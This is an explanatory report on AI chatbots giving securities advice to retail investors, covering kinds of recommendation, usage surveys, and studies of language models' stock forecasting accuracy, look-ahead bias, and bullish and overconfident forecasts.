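# AI-generated securities advice: bullish and bearish verdicts, personal recommendations and the risk to retail investors

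## What is AI-generated securities advice, and who relies on it?

AI-generated securities advice is text from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that bears on whether someone should buy, hold or sell a security. Securities are tradable claims on a company, a government or a pool of assets, such as shares, bonds and funds. Retail investors are people who invest their own money. Since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, a growing number of them have asked it questions they would once have taken to a broker or a newspaper. The answers range from a company's sales figures to a suggestion that the reader put a quarter of her savings into one stock.

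### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a 34-year-old investor with $20,000 in savings notices that a chipmaker's shares have dropped by a fifth and asks a chatbot what happened. The reply gives the company's latest quarterly revenue, the date of its earnings report and its price-to-earnings ratio. These are facts, and she can check each against the company's filings.

Suppose a retail investor asks a chatbot whether a company's shares have fallen too far. If it answers that they should recover within the year, it has given a directional verdict, a statement that a price will rise (a bullish verdict) or fall (a bearish one). She can check that verdict only against the later price, not against a company filing, and one correct verdict is weak evidence of skill because a coin toss would often be right too.

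She next asks whether the stock is a buy. The answer "Yes, at this price" is a general recommendation, because it would be the same for a student or a pensioner. A bare "buy" is also a directional verdict, because it implies a view of the price. But a bullish verdict need not lead to a purchase. An investor who expects a share to rise may still have good reason not to buy it, for instance because she needs the money in the spring.

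Finally she mentions her age, her $20,000 and the fact that risk does not bother her. The chatbot suggests $5,000 in the chipmaker and the rest in a fund that tracks the whole market. That is a personal recommendation: advice to buy, sell or hold a particular investment, presented as suitable for a particular person or based on that person's circumstances. She has gone through all four kinds of answer in about two minutes, and nothing on the screen marked the crossings. (Regulators do draw lines here, though not in the same place in every country.)

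An investor may not have to supply her personal details. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for its money features, shows two answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT offers generic tips on saving, such as ordering fewer takeaways. With access, it cites a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks since February, and proposes a cap of $450 a month on eating out. The example concerns budgeting, but an answer about a share can draw on personal data in the same way, so a general question can produce a personal recommendation.

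A request that looks like a search for facts can also ask for a verdict, depending on its wording. *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (Axios, 2025) describes a demonstration of Cortex, the assistant in the brokerage app Robinhood, in which someone asked for "five stocks that have been unfairly punished by the market". Any list given in answer implies that those five stocks are priced too low. By contrast, one of Robinhood's sample questions asks for large companies with low price-to-earnings ratios, which can be answered from a database alone.

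### Return, risk and the person who bears it

The return on an investment is its gain or loss, including dividends, as a percentage of the sum invested. If $20,000 becomes $21,400 in a year, the return is 7%. Volatility measures how widely returns vary around their average, usually as a standard deviation. If a share's yearly returns followed a bell curve with an average of 8% and a volatility of 40%, they would fall between −32% and +48% in about two years out of three.

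Diversification means spreading money over investments that do not all move together. For n shares held in equal amounts, each with volatility σ and with the same correlation ρ between any two of them, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If each share has a volatility (σ) of 40% and the correlation between any two (ρ) is 0.25, twenty shares together have a volatility of about 21%. Adding more shares brings the figure close to 20% but never below it, because some of the risk is common to all of them. If the shares have the same expected return, an investor who puts everything into the chipmaker takes on nearly twice the volatility without earning more on average.

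How much risk an investor should take depends on her risk tolerance and her risk capacity, which people often confuse. Risk tolerance is how much risk she is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss she can afford, given her income, savings, debts and time horizon. Suppose she would not be troubled if her savings halved, but she needs $15,000 of them for a house deposit in eighteen months. She has a high tolerance but a low capacity, and an adviser who knew only her tolerance would badly misjudge how much risk she should take. The law requires a recommendation to fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and willingness to take risk, a requirement known as suitability.

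### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model to make the correct prediction more likely. The text includes company filings, analysts' notes, news stories and forum tips, so the model learns facts about companies and the tone in which people write about their shares.

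Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. A grader can tell at once whether an answer is clear and complete, but it takes a year or more to find out whether a share tip was good. OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT on personal finance, for example, combines the quality and accuracy of responses into one score but does not measure whether anyone made or lost money. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the answers, and the company's GPT-5.5 Thinking model scored 79 out of 100 in May 2026.

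The program usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the second time. Its training data ends at some date, so for today's price it depends on data supplied by the surrounding product, such as search results, a market-data service or the user's own account.

### Chatbots, brokerage assistants and robo-advisers

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not built or licensed to give investment advice, but over 2026 their makers have involved them much more in people's finances. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users, including those on the free plan, can now link bank and brokerage accounts and ask how their portfolio is divided or how their holdings moved that day. ChatGPT cannot trade, and OpenAI describes it as "not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer".

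Anthropic began a similar test for paying American subscribers in November 2026, and Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Claude's access is narrower than ChatGPT's. It can read an investment account's balance but not its holdings or trades, and Anthropic says the feature is not intended to provide investment advice (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*). A user can still open an ordinary chat, type in a list of shares and ask which to sell.

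Brokerage assistants are built into the app where the customer trades. Robinhood's Cortex is open to Gold subscribers, who pay $5 a month, and more than one million retail investors had used it by June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood brings AI-powered Cortex to RIAs on TradePMR* (2026). It uses the customer's account, market data, licensed news and analyst ratings, but has no access to the open web or social media. Its Digests feature explains why a stock is moving. Lane's *Cortex Digests is here*, which introduced the feature to British customers, describes a quick review of news, analyst reports and technical information, which is mostly the factual kind of answer.

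Robinhood says that Cortex "cannot give buy or sell recommendations or predict future price moves", but it can prepare an order. Under Robinhood's February 2026 terms, a customer who asks to trade may get a ticket already filled in, and nothing goes through until she confirms it. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents this as the product's advantage, arguing that the best general assistants can reason about investing but can neither see a customer's positions nor act on them. The claim that they cannot see positions was already out of date for Americans who had linked a brokerage account to ChatGPT. The limit on acting is also easing. Robinhood said in May 2026 that customers would soon be able to direct AI agents to trade shares from a separate account, as Bloomberg reported in *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). An assistant built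 into a brokerage also has a ready audience, since brokerage firms' research and tools are among the sources that American investors use most, according to *Investors in the United States* (2025), a survey report from the FINRA Foundation, the charitable arm of the body that oversees US brokers.

Robo-advisers are older, and most don't need a language model. The customer fills in a questionnaire about age, goals, time horizon and reaction to losses. Fixed rules turn the answers into a score that determines which ready-made mix of funds the customer gets, and software rebalances the mix when markets move it away from its targets. Betterment and Wealthfront are long-established American examples. Unlike a chatbot, a robo-adviser gives the same portfolio to any two customers who give the same answers, and an examiner can read the rule that produced it. The legal status also differs. Robinhood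 runs its managed portfolios through a separate company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an investment adviser, but it states in its terms for Cortex that the assistant is not one.

Journalists often call all of these products "robo-advice". The Japan Times, for example, linked the use of chatbots for stock picking to a forecast that robo-advisory revenues would reach $471 billion in 2029. That forecast covers every company selling automated financial advice, so it doesn't measure how many people follow a chatbot's tips.

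### Who uses them

The longest-running figures come from eToro, a trading platform with an obvious commercial interest in the subject. *One in ten retail investors using Chat GPT-style AI* (eToro, 2023) reported that 11% of 10,000 retail investors in 13 countries were using AI tools to help pick or alter their investments. The share was 13% in 2024 and 19% in August 2025, when the research company Opinium surveyed 11,000 investors for eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025). The 13% figure is still cited as the 2025 result because The Japan Times printed it that September. Respondents had to hold at least one investment but did not have to be eToro customers. As reasons for being open to using AI, 42% cited saving time on research and 28% said it would make better decisions than they would.

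American figures vary far more. The lowest comes from Verasight's poll of all adults, *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026). The highest comes from a press release from the financial website Investing.com, *Nearly two-thirds of retail investors now use AI to inform investment decisions* (2026). Three other surveys fall in between: a YouGov poll, the American part of eToro's survey, reported in *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025), and a Gallup study described by Kemp in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Gallup's American sample was 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, according to The Commercial Record (2026).

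| Survey | People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, March 2026 | 1,000 adults | Made a specific investment based on what they learned from AI | 5% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | The same adults | Researched investment options with AI | 11% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 854 investors without a current adviser | Use AI to learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |
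| Gallup, in Kemp, March–April 2026 | Adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | Sought guidance from AI tools | 18% |
| eToro, August 2025 | 1,000 retail investors | Use AI tools to pick or alter investments | 30% |
| Investing.com, *Nearly two-thirds of retail investors now use AI to inform investment decisions*, April 2026 | Retail investors | Use AI to inform investment decisions | Nearly two-thirds |

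Part of the gap exists because the pollsters surveyed different groups. A little over half of the adults in YouGov's full sample held investments, so Verasight's 5% of all adults would be about 10% of investors, which is still only a third of eToro's figure. Some of the remaining gap may be due to panels that attract keen traders and to the phrase "AI tools", which can include stock screeners as well as chatbots. The safest conclusion is that several million Americans have bought an investment based on an AI answer and that many more have used one for research. OpenAI's figure of 200 million people a month who ask ChatGPT about money does not narrow this estimate, because it includes budgeting as well as investing.

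AI use falls steeply with age. In YouGov's poll, 25% of Gen Z investors without an adviser used AI to learn about investing, compared with 4% of baby boomers. Use also varies with financial circumstances. Kemp reports that among Americans who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of those whom Gallup classes as financially fulfilled. In the same two groups, 14% and 60% had used a professional adviser. The gap in AI use is small, but the figures suggest that people with little capacity for loss are at least as likely as others to ask a chatbot, and much less likely to have anyone else check the answer.

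Experienced users can find these tools very useful. The Japan Times describes Jeremy Leung, a former UBS analyst, who tells ChatGPT to act as a "short analyst", someone looking for shares to bet against, and to make the case against a stock. Leung knows the answer is bearish because he asked for that, but a beginner who asks a leading question may not realise that its wording influenced the answer.

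*Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports a survey conducted on 24 July 2026 of 666 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% who trusted the press and 29% who trusted social media influencers. American adults in general are less trusting. No more than three in ten told Gallup that they had even some confidence in AI's financial expertise, though the two questions differ and Gallup's respondents include older people and non-investors.

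In the FCA's sample, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources. But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from Britain's official schemes if AI advice failed them. In addition, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, though many of them may never have done so.

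## Can a language model tell which way a share price will move?

A language model can usually tell whether a piece of news is good or bad for a company. Predicting whether the share price will rise from its current level is much harder, because other investors have already read the same news and traded on it.

Suppose a drugmaker announces one evening that a trial has succeeded. Its shares closed at $50 and open the next morning at $58. A chatbot that calls the news bullish is right, but an investor who reads its answer that morning has to pay $58, and she gains only if $58 is still too low. The efficient-market hypothesis is the idea that prices already reflect all public information. It is not exactly true, but a mispricing that anyone can find by reading headlines tends to disappear quickly, because the people who find it trade on it and their trades correct the price.

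Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the speed of this process with 2026 headlines about ten heavily covered American companies. Within about an hour of news about earnings or company forecasts, the shares moved 0.40% relative to the market in the direction of the news. A trader who acted then and held until the next day's close earned a further 0.41% on average after costs. But the results varied so much that this gain could easily have been luck. The t-statistic, which compares an average with its margin of error, was 1.1, and researchers usually want about 2.

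### The arithmetic of a hit rate

Suppose that a share moves up or down by the same percentage m in each period, that a forecaster calls the direction correctly with probability p, and that buying and selling again costs c. A correct call earns m and a wrong one loses m, so the expected gain per trade is

p × m − (1 − p) × m − c = (2p − 1)m − c

At p = 53%, m = 1% and c = 0.10%, this comes to 0.06% − 0.10% = −0.04%. An investor who traded on such forecasts every day for a year would lose about 10% of her money, even though the forecasts were right more often than wrong. She needs a hit rate of ½(1 + c/m), or 55%, to break even.

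Waiting for bigger moves lowers the break-even hit rate, to 51% if m is 5%. But bigger moves take longer, so there are fewer forecasts to judge, and a small edge is hard to tell from luck. Distinguishing a hit rate of 53% from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 1,100 independent forecasts, or more than 90 years of monthly forecasts on one share.

A hit rate also means little unless one knows how often prices rose. If a share rises in 60 of 100 periods, a model that always gives a bullish verdict scores 60%. A model that gives mixed verdicts and scores 57% looks better than a coin toss but does worse than the model that is always bullish. Returns can mislead in the same way, because almost any collection of shares makes money in a rising market. Researchers therefore look for alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from its exposure to the whole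 market and to common styles, such as growth companies or shares that have recently performed well.

### Headlines and the next day's return

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a language model can predict share price movements. Lopez-Lira and Tang have since extended their data to 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. They used a version of GPT-4 whose training data stopped in September 2021, so it could not have learned what happened next. They told it to act as a financial expert and asked whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term.

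GPT-4's answers often reflected more than the tone of a headline. In December 2023 the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment score rated the headline positive for Humana. GPT-4 rated it negative, on the ground that Humana's shareholders had lost a possible takeover premium.

Lopez-Lira and Tang then simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) On overnight news, the portfolio gained on 93% of days if it traded at the previous evening's closing price, which was impossible in practice because the news came out after the close. When it traded at the next morning's opening price, it gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. For news released during trading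 hours, the figures for trades an investor could have made were 55% and 0.50%. Only these lower hit rates are relevant to an investor's decision, and they measure how often the whole portfolio made money, not how often individual verdicts were correct.

The effect was strongest in trades that retail investors would find awkward to make. On overnight news, bets against bad-news shares earned 0.26% a day and purchases of good-news shares earned 0.08%, but most people who ask a chatbot about a stock are thinking of buying it. Company size mattered even more. Each step up in GPT-4's rating, from bad to uncertain or from uncertain to good, was associated with an extra 0.49% of next-day return among the smallest companies and 0.09% among the rest. Prices did not drift after bad news about the largest companies. They also did not drift after earnings reports or clinical trial results, which many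 traders watch, but they did drift for about two days after insider share dealings and dividend announcements.

Whether trading on these predictions is profitable depends on trading costs. Without costs, the simulated portfolio returned about 700% over the whole period. A cost of 0.05% for each purchase and sale cut that to a little over 300%, 0.10% cut it to a little over 100%, and 0.20% turned it into a loss. The portfolio replaced nearly all its holdings every day, and the shares of small companies, where the signal was strongest, usually cost the most to trade.

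The profits also shrank as more people used language models. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of cash by volatility, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang had predicted such a decline from a theoretical model in which many traders act on the same reading of a headline, pushing the price to the right level sooner and leaving less profit for later traders. They call the evidence suggestive because market conditions also changed. If they are right, a better language model does not necessarily help the investor who uses it, because professional traders have it too.

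Bullishness alone seems to be a poor guide to which way a share price will move. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) tested language-model scores of bullishness for AMC, GameStop and Nokia, three shares that became famous through online enthusiasm. The scores explained almost none of the next day's returns. A composite indicator explained more of AMC's returns, but higher scores went with lower returns.

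### When the model already knows the outcome

Many tests of a model's stock forecasting use years that its training data cover. The data may therefore include the outcomes the model is supposed to predict, a problem called look-ahead bias.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) describes a case in which a model may have remembered a price rise rather than predicted it. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data run to December 2023, rates the headline about the loan as good news. But when it is given only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, without the headline, and asked which way the shares went, it still gives "up" a probability of 99.99%.

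Gao and colleagues tested this by offering the model three answers for each company and date, "up", "down" and "unknown", and adding together the probabilities of the first two. A sum near one suggests that the model has stored an outcome, and a sum near zero suggests that it has not. The sum was at least 0.95 for about 23% of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. In 2024, after the training data ended, it was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 questions.

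They then checked whether the headline verdicts predicted returns better where the sum was high. A one-step improvement in the verdict was associated with 0.14% of extra next-day return where the model had stored nothing about the outcome, and 0.30% where it appeared to have full recall of the outcome, so memory roughly doubled the apparent skill in those cases. Some skill remained without memory. On the 2024 headlines, where recall was impossible, the same improvement was associated with 0.44% of extra return (t = 6.47), before costs. This supports Lopez-Lira and Tang's central finding with a different model and different headlines.

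Newer models can also recall past share price movements. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right in 75% of cases, whereas always giving the more common answer would have scored 53%. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites a finding by Benhenda that models can reproduce S&P 500 prices from their training period verbatim. Hiding company names and dates is a common but partial remedy, because a distinctive event can still identify a company. Memory doesn't always affect forecasts. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna price data and then added the real names, its forecasts got no better. Researchers therefore have to test for the bias in each task, and the surest protection is to use data from after the training cutoff.

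In *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that its developers keep updating, models were more accurate on share prices from January 2023 to June 2024, which their training covered, than on prices from October 2025 to April 2026, which it did not.

Even if the model remembers nothing, a forecast can look good because the test lets it trade on news before publication. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 headlines: buy after a company beats expectations or raises its forecast, and sell short after the opposite. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, it treated a headline from 4.05 p.m. as known at the 4 p.m. close, and the rule earned 0.32% a trade. When Wang let the rule trade only after publication, at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% a trade.

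The other error is to pick the test companies with hindsight. Wang's 56 large American companies, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that shrank. FINSABER, a test of language-model strategies over two decades, corrected for both this error and look-ahead bias. Much of the models' alpha then disappeared, according to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026).

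### Ten live months at Spain's securities regulator

A live test avoids these problems because an outcome that has not happened yet cannot leak. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, describes a live test that comes closer than most to what a retail investor does. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, by their chance of beating the index over the coming month. For each set of scores, they formed a portfolio that bought the five highest-rated shares and sold short the five lowest.

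They prompted the models in three ways. The simple question told the model to act as a financial manager and left the method to it. The structured prompt prescribed a formula with six weighted categories: valuation, growth, financial health, price trends, the outlook for the sector, and sentiment. For what the paper calls chain-of-thought reasoning, a person went through the structured answers one by one and had the model correct its mistakes. (The term usually means only that a model writes out its steps, so the human part is easy to miss.)

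There was plenty to correct. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list 22 kinds of error in four groups:

- **Finding data.** One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish travel-technology firm Amadeus IT Group. Another combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price.
- **Understanding finance.** Models treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, when it can mean that a share is cheap.
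- **Calculating.** A weighted score came out at 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56.
- **Checking and explaining.** A model admitted that it had a company's return on equity wrong, then went on using the wrong figure. Another gave every bank the same score of 0.85.

The paper describes the kinds of error but gives no error rates, on the grounds that these depend too much on the prompt and the model. The errors became less common over the ten months, but all four groups were still present in January 2026. A beginner would struggle to spot most of them, because the surrounding explanation read just as smoothly when the numbers were wrong.

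The returns below are averages across the models. The last column shows the results when Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also uploaded each company's official filings from the previous month and averaged the new score with the original.

| Way of prompting | Monthly return above the index | Models with a statistically significant gain | Correct calls on whether a share would beat the index | Monthly return above the index, with filings |
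|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0 of 4 | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 2 of 4 | 57.9% | 1.7% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 4 of 4 | 57.1% | 2.0% |

The simple question, the closest to ordinary use, produced a return that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and ChatGPT's portfolio trailed the index by 0.72% a month. With the structured prompt, Gemini and Perplexity had statistically significant gains, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not. With human correction, all four had significant gains, although DeepSeek's barely reached significance.

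The paper offers only thin evidence for its conclusion that the models can beat the market if someone supervises them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that each average rests on ten monthly results, and their portfolio rules leave out the cost of trading and of borrowing the shares sold short. Human correction did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. The extra profit came from the ten shares at the extremes of each ranking, where a few lucky picks can make a large difference. Some of the corrected conversations also continued past the first trading day of the month, so the reviewers may have known how prices had begun to move, although they were supposed to use only earlier information.

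It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language models. A spreadsheet could follow the steps in the structured prompt, but the study did not compare the results with those of a spreadsheet or an analyst working alone. A person who can catch a misread balance sheet could perhaps have ranked the companies without help.

The filings helped most with the simple question, where the investor gave the least guidance, nearly tripling the average return and raising accuracy from 55.4% to 57.9%. The average return fell for the other two ways of prompting, largely because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents to the end. Gemini was left out of this test because its free version could not open attachments when the study began. For ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, the paper's figures imply that filings raised the average monthly return from about −0.1% to 1.8% for the simple question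 and from 1.9% to 2.7% for the structured prompt, but lowered it from about 3.2% to 2.9% for the human-corrected result. Attaching a company's latest filing is therefore sensible for someone who would otherwise ask only the simple question, but the answer is still not a forecast worth trading on, especially as annual and half-yearly reports come out a month or two after the period they describe.

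### Other tests on unseen data

The most favourable live result comes from the United States and covers almost the same ten months. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, asked the latest version of a leading American chatbot, which they do not name, to rate every company in the Russell 1000 index from −5 to +5 each night. The chatbot searched the web itself and produced nearly 156,000 sets of ratings. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, reselected each morning, gained about 50% between April 2025 and January 2026, while the index gained about 26%. The portfolio's alpha was 0.18% a day (t = 2.46), and Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that.

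Outside the top 20, the advantage faded quickly. Across all the companies, the correlation between a share's rating and its next-day return was essentially zero, and the lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. Neither a "sell" verdict nor a mildly positive one was measurably useful for predicting returns. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is consistent across sources, while company spin and cheerful social media posts obscure bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang found more profit in bad news, but they found it among small companies and saw no drift after bad news about the largest ones. The Russell 1000 contains only large and medium-sized companies, which may explain the difference.

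Wang's results are much less encouraging. In simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026, six models from four vendors managed portfolios of up to ten shares chosen from the 56 large companies. They traded once a week and saw each headline only after its publication. From 2 January to 11 November 2026, the S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%, while the models, with company names hidden, averaged between −0.6% and 8.1%, partly because they kept much of their money in cash. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Half of the 9,101 decisions to buy or sell came out ahead over the following five days. Overall, the decisions did no better than versions in which Wang had swapped the share for a random one from the same sector.

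All five models that traded actively tended to choose shares with positive headlines. But when Wang removed the headlines from two of them, or gave them headlines about the wrong company, their returns did not measurably change. In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of the day's headlines was faintly correlated with the next day's return (0.021), but a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and each sale would have erased the profit. As with the hit rate, the signal probably exists, but an ordinary investor could not have earned anything from it.

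*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports similar results for trading models tested on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, with names and dates masked to varying degrees. Market movements and common investment styles explained most of the returns. One model showed about zero skill at choosing shares, and the others scored measurably below zero. In *LEAF*, the models' forecasts of market prices did no better than assuming the price would stay the same.

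A single good quarter is very little evidence that a model can predict share prices. *NextFund* (2026) followed eight recent models through the first half of 2026. On Chinese shares, GLM-5.1 led in the first quarter with a gain of 9.76%, but all eight lost money in the second. The same model can also produce quite different results from the same information. In Wang's test, two runs that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that nobody can rerun a live test, because its trading days have passed. An investor who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's winning picks can't tell whether other runs of the same prompt lost money.

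Chen and Pu's result may differ from Wang's because the studies were set up differently. Wang did not test the largest models, gave them at most three headlines per share instead of a web search, and used only very large companies, whose prices adjust fastest. Chen and Pu covered a single period, when the market was mostly rising, and call their draft preliminary. A strong model with live search may still be able to pick out a few shares that will do well the next day. To profit from that, an investor would have to rate a thousand companies every night and trade the top 20 every morning. Chen and Pu's ratings did not predict returns for shares outside the top 20, so someone who asks whether to buy one particular share gets a verdict with no demonstrated predictive value unless the share is one of those 20.

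## Are models' verdicts too bullish and too confident?

Language models predict price rises more often than they happen, and a 2026 test found this in three current models. Many are also more confident than their accuracy justifies, though this varies by developer and type of question. Several of the best-known results come from older models, and the size of the bias depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

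### What one word leaves out

Suppose a share's return over the next month follows a bell curve with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 8%. Zero lies 0.125 standard deviations below the average, and about 55% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the chance of a gain is about 55%. The middle 80% of outcomes lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the average:

1% ± 1.28 × 8%, or from about −9% to +11%

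A chatbot that calls this share bullish is right, because the share is more likely to rise than fall. But an investor who reads only that verdict does not learn that she has a 45% chance of losing money over the month, and a 10% chance of losing more than 9%.

"Bullish" would also describe a much less volatile share. With an average return of 0.25% and a standard deviation of 2%, the chance of a gain is again 55%, but the middle 80% of outcomes runs only from −2.3% to +2.8%. An investor might reasonably put four times as much money into this share as into the first, but she can't distinguish them if all she has is the verdict "bullish".

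A forecast is too bullish if its average is too high. It is too confident if its range is too narrow, or if its stated probability is further from 50% than the results justify. Researchers test confidence by checking calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Of events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. A well-calibrated model can still lack skill. If 55% of shares rise in a typical month, a model that gives every share a 55% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help investors choose between them.

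### Last week's winners

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was too bullish and too confident. Their first experiment used records from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten shares by their return over the coming week. For each of 1,283 contests, they gave GPT-4o each share's previous 12 weekly returns, without names or dates, and asked it to rank the shares.

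GPT-4o ranked recent winners highest. The latest week's return influenced its rankings more than ten times as much as the previous week's, compared with about three times for human contestants. Economists call this habit extrapolation, and over a week it is usually a mistake, because shares that have just done well tend to do slightly worse the next week. The shares that GPT-4o and the human contestants ranked higher therefore tended to do worse than those they ranked lower.

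GPT-4o's forecasts responded most strongly to recent gains, whereas people in the contests reacted most to losses. If an investor asks about a share because it has just jumped, that jump is what raises GPT-4o's forecast the most.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated contests that used returns from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memory of past prices doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o also extrapolated just as much when they relabelled the returns as changes in companies' cash flows. It seems to extrapolate from any series of financial figures.

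Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's returns over the previous year, for each of 438 months, and asked for a bullish, neutral or bearish verdict on the next six months. The most recent months again influenced the verdicts most, although past returns did not predict what followed. When they asked for reasons, the answers mostly cited recent positive returns as a sign of momentum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview gave similar verdicts, which had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with GPT-4o's.

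Telling GPT-4o to think step by step or to avoid human biases made little difference. The best prompt summarised research showing that investors extrapolate and are usually wrong to do so, and asked GPT-4o to consider whether the recent pattern might reverse. That prompt cut the weight GPT-4o gave to the latest month by only about 30%. GPT-4o can define extrapolation bias when asked, so the problem isn't a lack of knowledge.

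According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk Green gave in January 2026, a real fix probably requires changing the model itself. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, did this with Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that anyone can download. Before the change, each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After further training on share returns from 2001 to 2011, the same extra point lowered the forecast by 0.12 points when the model was tested on returns from 2016 to 2024, which fits the tendency of share returns to reverse. The training cost a few hundred dollars, which a brokerage could easily afford, but a customer using a chat window can only change the prompt.

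None of the models in these extrapolation tests dates from 2026, so it is unclear how strongly today's chatbots extrapolate.

### Forecasts of 2% a month

To test for optimism, Chen and colleagues picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten shares in each, from very small companies to very large ones. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of each share's monthly returns and asked for the return it expected the next month, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Of the 500 answers, 485 were usable.

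The forecasts averaged 2.0% a month. The returns in the data averaged 1.38%, and the shares went on to return 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the forecast return is 27% and the actual return is 14%.

The gap between the forecasts and past returns is statistically significant, but the gap with the returns that followed is less certain (p = 0.11) because monthly returns are so noisy. Chen and colleagues do report a highly significant difference in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. They also asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, and the answers averaged 4.11%, which would turn $20,000 into about $2.5 million over that period.

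Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. This is not a fault in itself, since investors would rarely hold a share they expected to lose money. But the forecasts were also too high in the middle and at the top of the distribution, where avoiding negative forecasts would make no difference.

GPT-4o's optimism also depended on how Chen and colleagues presented the data. Its forecasts were above the historical average when they showed it a bar chart of monthly returns, but below the average when they showed it a line chart of the price over the same months. The two sets of forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points a month. Someone who uploads a screenshot of a price chart may therefore get a gloomier forecast than someone who pastes in the returns behind it.

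The low and high figures should have enclosed 80% of the results, but they enclosed only 69.3%. Simply using the 10th and 90th percentiles of each share's past returns would have enclosed 78%. GPT-4o's range was too narrow, but mostly at the top:

| Result | Well-calibrated forecast | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 11.4% |
| Inside the range | 80% | 69.3% |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 19.3% |

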